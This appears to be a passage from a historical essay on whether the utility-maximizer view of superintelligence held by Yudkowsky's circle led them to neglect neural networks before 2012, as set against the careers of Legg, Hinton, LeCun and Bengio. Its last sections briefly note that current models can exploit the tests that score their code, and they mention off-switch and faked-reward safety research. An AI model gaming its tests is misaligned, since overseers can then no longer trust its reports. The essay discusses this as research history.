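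*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* suggests another dividing line. It contrasts the view that the brain is largely a general learning machine with an older view, popular in evolutionary psychology and research on cognitive biases, that evolution built the brain out of specialized modules. The two views lead to different expectations about the likely route to AGI and the usefulness of neuroscience. Legg's thesis leaned toward the first view, citing ferrets whose visual and auditory cortex could take over each other's functions. Yudkowsky wrote a great deal about evolutionary psychology and cognitive biases. If beliefs about the brain decided who backed neural networks, Legg and Yudkowsky could agree about what goals a superintelligent machine would have and still disagree about how people would build it. This explanation is a plausible rival to the framing claim, though two people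 are too few to test it well.

### One founder

People know about Legg because his company succeeded. Someone with the same views who joined a failed startup would be forgotten by now, and so would a student who stayed out of machine learning because of the theory.

How we came to hear of the counterexample matters a great deal for the discouragement version of the claim, but not for the barrier version. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 researchers without the picture took up neural networks, but only 10 out of every 100 who held it did. The picture would then have cut the chance of taking up neural networks by two thirds, yet every 100 people who held it would still include ten like Legg. To estimate the real effect, we would need to know how many people held the picture in the 2000s and what each of them worked on, but nobody has collected this information.

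Other people moved from AIXI to deep learning, but their cases are weaker evidence. Leike and Everitt did so after most of the field had adopted neural networks. Veness worked on both MC-AIXI and DeepMind's Atari agents, but his papers on them don't show whether he was worried about superintelligence.

### People who never held the picture

The framing claim compares people who held the picture with people who didn't, so both groups have to be in the table.

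| | Backed neural networks before 2012 | Didn't back them |
|---|---|---|
| Held the picture | Legg | Yudkowsky and most of SIAI |
| Didn't hold it | Hinton, LeCun, Bengio | Most computer vision researchers |

Computer vision is a cleaner comparison than AI as a whole. Many AI researchers had at least met the idea of an AI that maximizes something, because the leading AI textbook of the time, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, presented the field as the study of rational agents. But a program that labels photographs has no goals to worry about. The people who wrote such programs didn't need a theory of superintelligence, and most of them dismissed neural networks.

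*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how researchers in the "symbolic" tradition long mocked and ostracized those who worked on neural networks. Hinton started at Edinburgh in 1972, three years after a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had given many computer scientists the impression that such networks were nonsense. He recalls in *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, that people thought he was "just completely crazy". LeCun first came across Hinton through a paper written in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks.

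Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers, and then fell again. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that people "abandoned the whole idea of neural nets" between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Bengio had to pressure his students to work on neural networks because they feared conferences would reject their papers, according to KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015).

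Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was skeptical of neural networks, tells much the same story as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. His account is useful because those three eventually won, and winners may exaggerate how badly people once treated them. In Communications of the ACM, Malik remembers a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. He told Hinton that vision researchers would want to see results on the real-world images they used.

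Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group worked alongside Legg's in Lugano, thinks the neglect of neural networks has been exaggerated. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, he points to a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest, where a neural network did twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest artificial competitor. That shows the neglect was ending before the ImageNet contest. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, date the revival in speech recognition even earlier, to 2009, when two graduate students slightly beat the best existing result on a standard test. So Legg made his bet in the year the evidence for neural networks began to improve, ahead of most of the field but not alone.

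### Why the mainstream stayed away

One reason was theoretical. Training adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors, and many researchers expected it to get stuck where no small adjustment helped but the errors were still large. LeCun says that such points turned out to be rare, especially in large networks, and that experiments rather than theorems convinced people of this.

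Other reasons were about data and careers. Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that people doubted so much data would help. LeCun noted that many vision researchers had built their careers on hand-designing the features that a network would learn for itself.

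The reason closest to Yudkowsky's was opacity. In 2011 a computer vision conference rejected a paper on LeCun's networks despite its impressive results. By LeCun's account, the reviewers didn't know the method and disliked learned features because nobody could understand what was going on inside. Yudkowsky made nearly the same complaint, but the reviewers wanted to know how a network recognized pictures, and he wanted to know what it would do once it was powerful. Better test scores could satisfy the reviewers but not Yudkowsky, because he worried about situations nobody had tested.

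### What this does to the causal claim

The utility-maximizer picture was neither necessary nor sufficient for neglecting neural networks, since the skeptics in computer vision neglected them without it and Legg didn't neglect them even though he held it. The picture could still have made neglect more likely. But if nearly everyone neglected neural networks anyway, the picture couldn't have made much difference, and SIAI's behavior before 2012 needs no special explanation. If one AI researcher in ten backed neural networks, a group of ten picked at random would have a 35% chance of containing no backer. The people at SIAI also talked to each other and read the same things, which made it even more likely that they would all agree.

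Goertzel falls in between, since he took the danger seriously but rejected SIAI's demand for proof. He rejected SIAI's conclusions without becoming an early champion of deep learning. His own project, OpenCog, relied mainly on probabilistic logic and evolving programs.

The comparison is more informative after 2012, because the two groups no longer behaved alike. The winning network in that year's ImageNet contest almost halved the error rate. Malik remembers that vision researchers were impressed but argued about whether the result would carry over to other tasks, such as finding objects within a picture. They tested this, and within a year or two the evidence was clear. MIRI announced its machine learning program only in 2016 and shelved it about a year later.

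Ignorance can't explain much of that delay, since Muehlhauser already thought in 2013 that the quickest way to AGI probably involved machine learning. MIRI had other reasons to stay away, including its demand for rigor and its fear of speeding up AGI. A vision researcher who only wanted more accurate labels had neither concern. So the delay is some evidence for the demand-for-proof version, but it doesn't show what effect the picture would have had without that demand.

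### Which problems people studied

Muehlhauser's forecast also fits the choice-of-problems version, because MIRI's researchers went on studying proofs, logic and decision theory regardless.

MIRI says this work made no assumption about how people would build AGI. When several deep difficulties are tangled together, researchers can assume away all but one and study that one properly. Logic was a convenient setting for some of these problems, and Yudkowsky knew that it describes real reasoning badly. This is a fair defense of the method, but someone still had to choose which difficulty to keep. How an agent can trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does is an obvious question for someone who starts from an ideal reasoner with a goal to preserve, but much less so for someone who starts from a network that mistakes cloudy weather for tanks.

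The picture also affected how people imagined things going wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed a software-writing AI whose users give it a formal criterion for success, which it might then satisfy in some disastrous way. People now describe the program they want to Claude in ordinary English, and it usually understands what they mean. The worry remains in a different form, because today's models can still exploit the tests that score their code. The earlier arguments about misalignment can evidently still apply to neural networks, but they had to be translated into terms that fit them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* sets out to do this.

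Legg's career doesn't count against this version, and DeepMind's early safety research gives it some support. Legg and his colleagues backed neural networks, but several of the worlds they tested them in, such as those with an off switch or a faked reward, came from worries about ideal maximizers. However, Steinhardt and Amodei, who doubted that an AI would turn into a maximizer, chose some of the same problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they helped write, covers side effects and reward hacking but not the Löbian obstacle.
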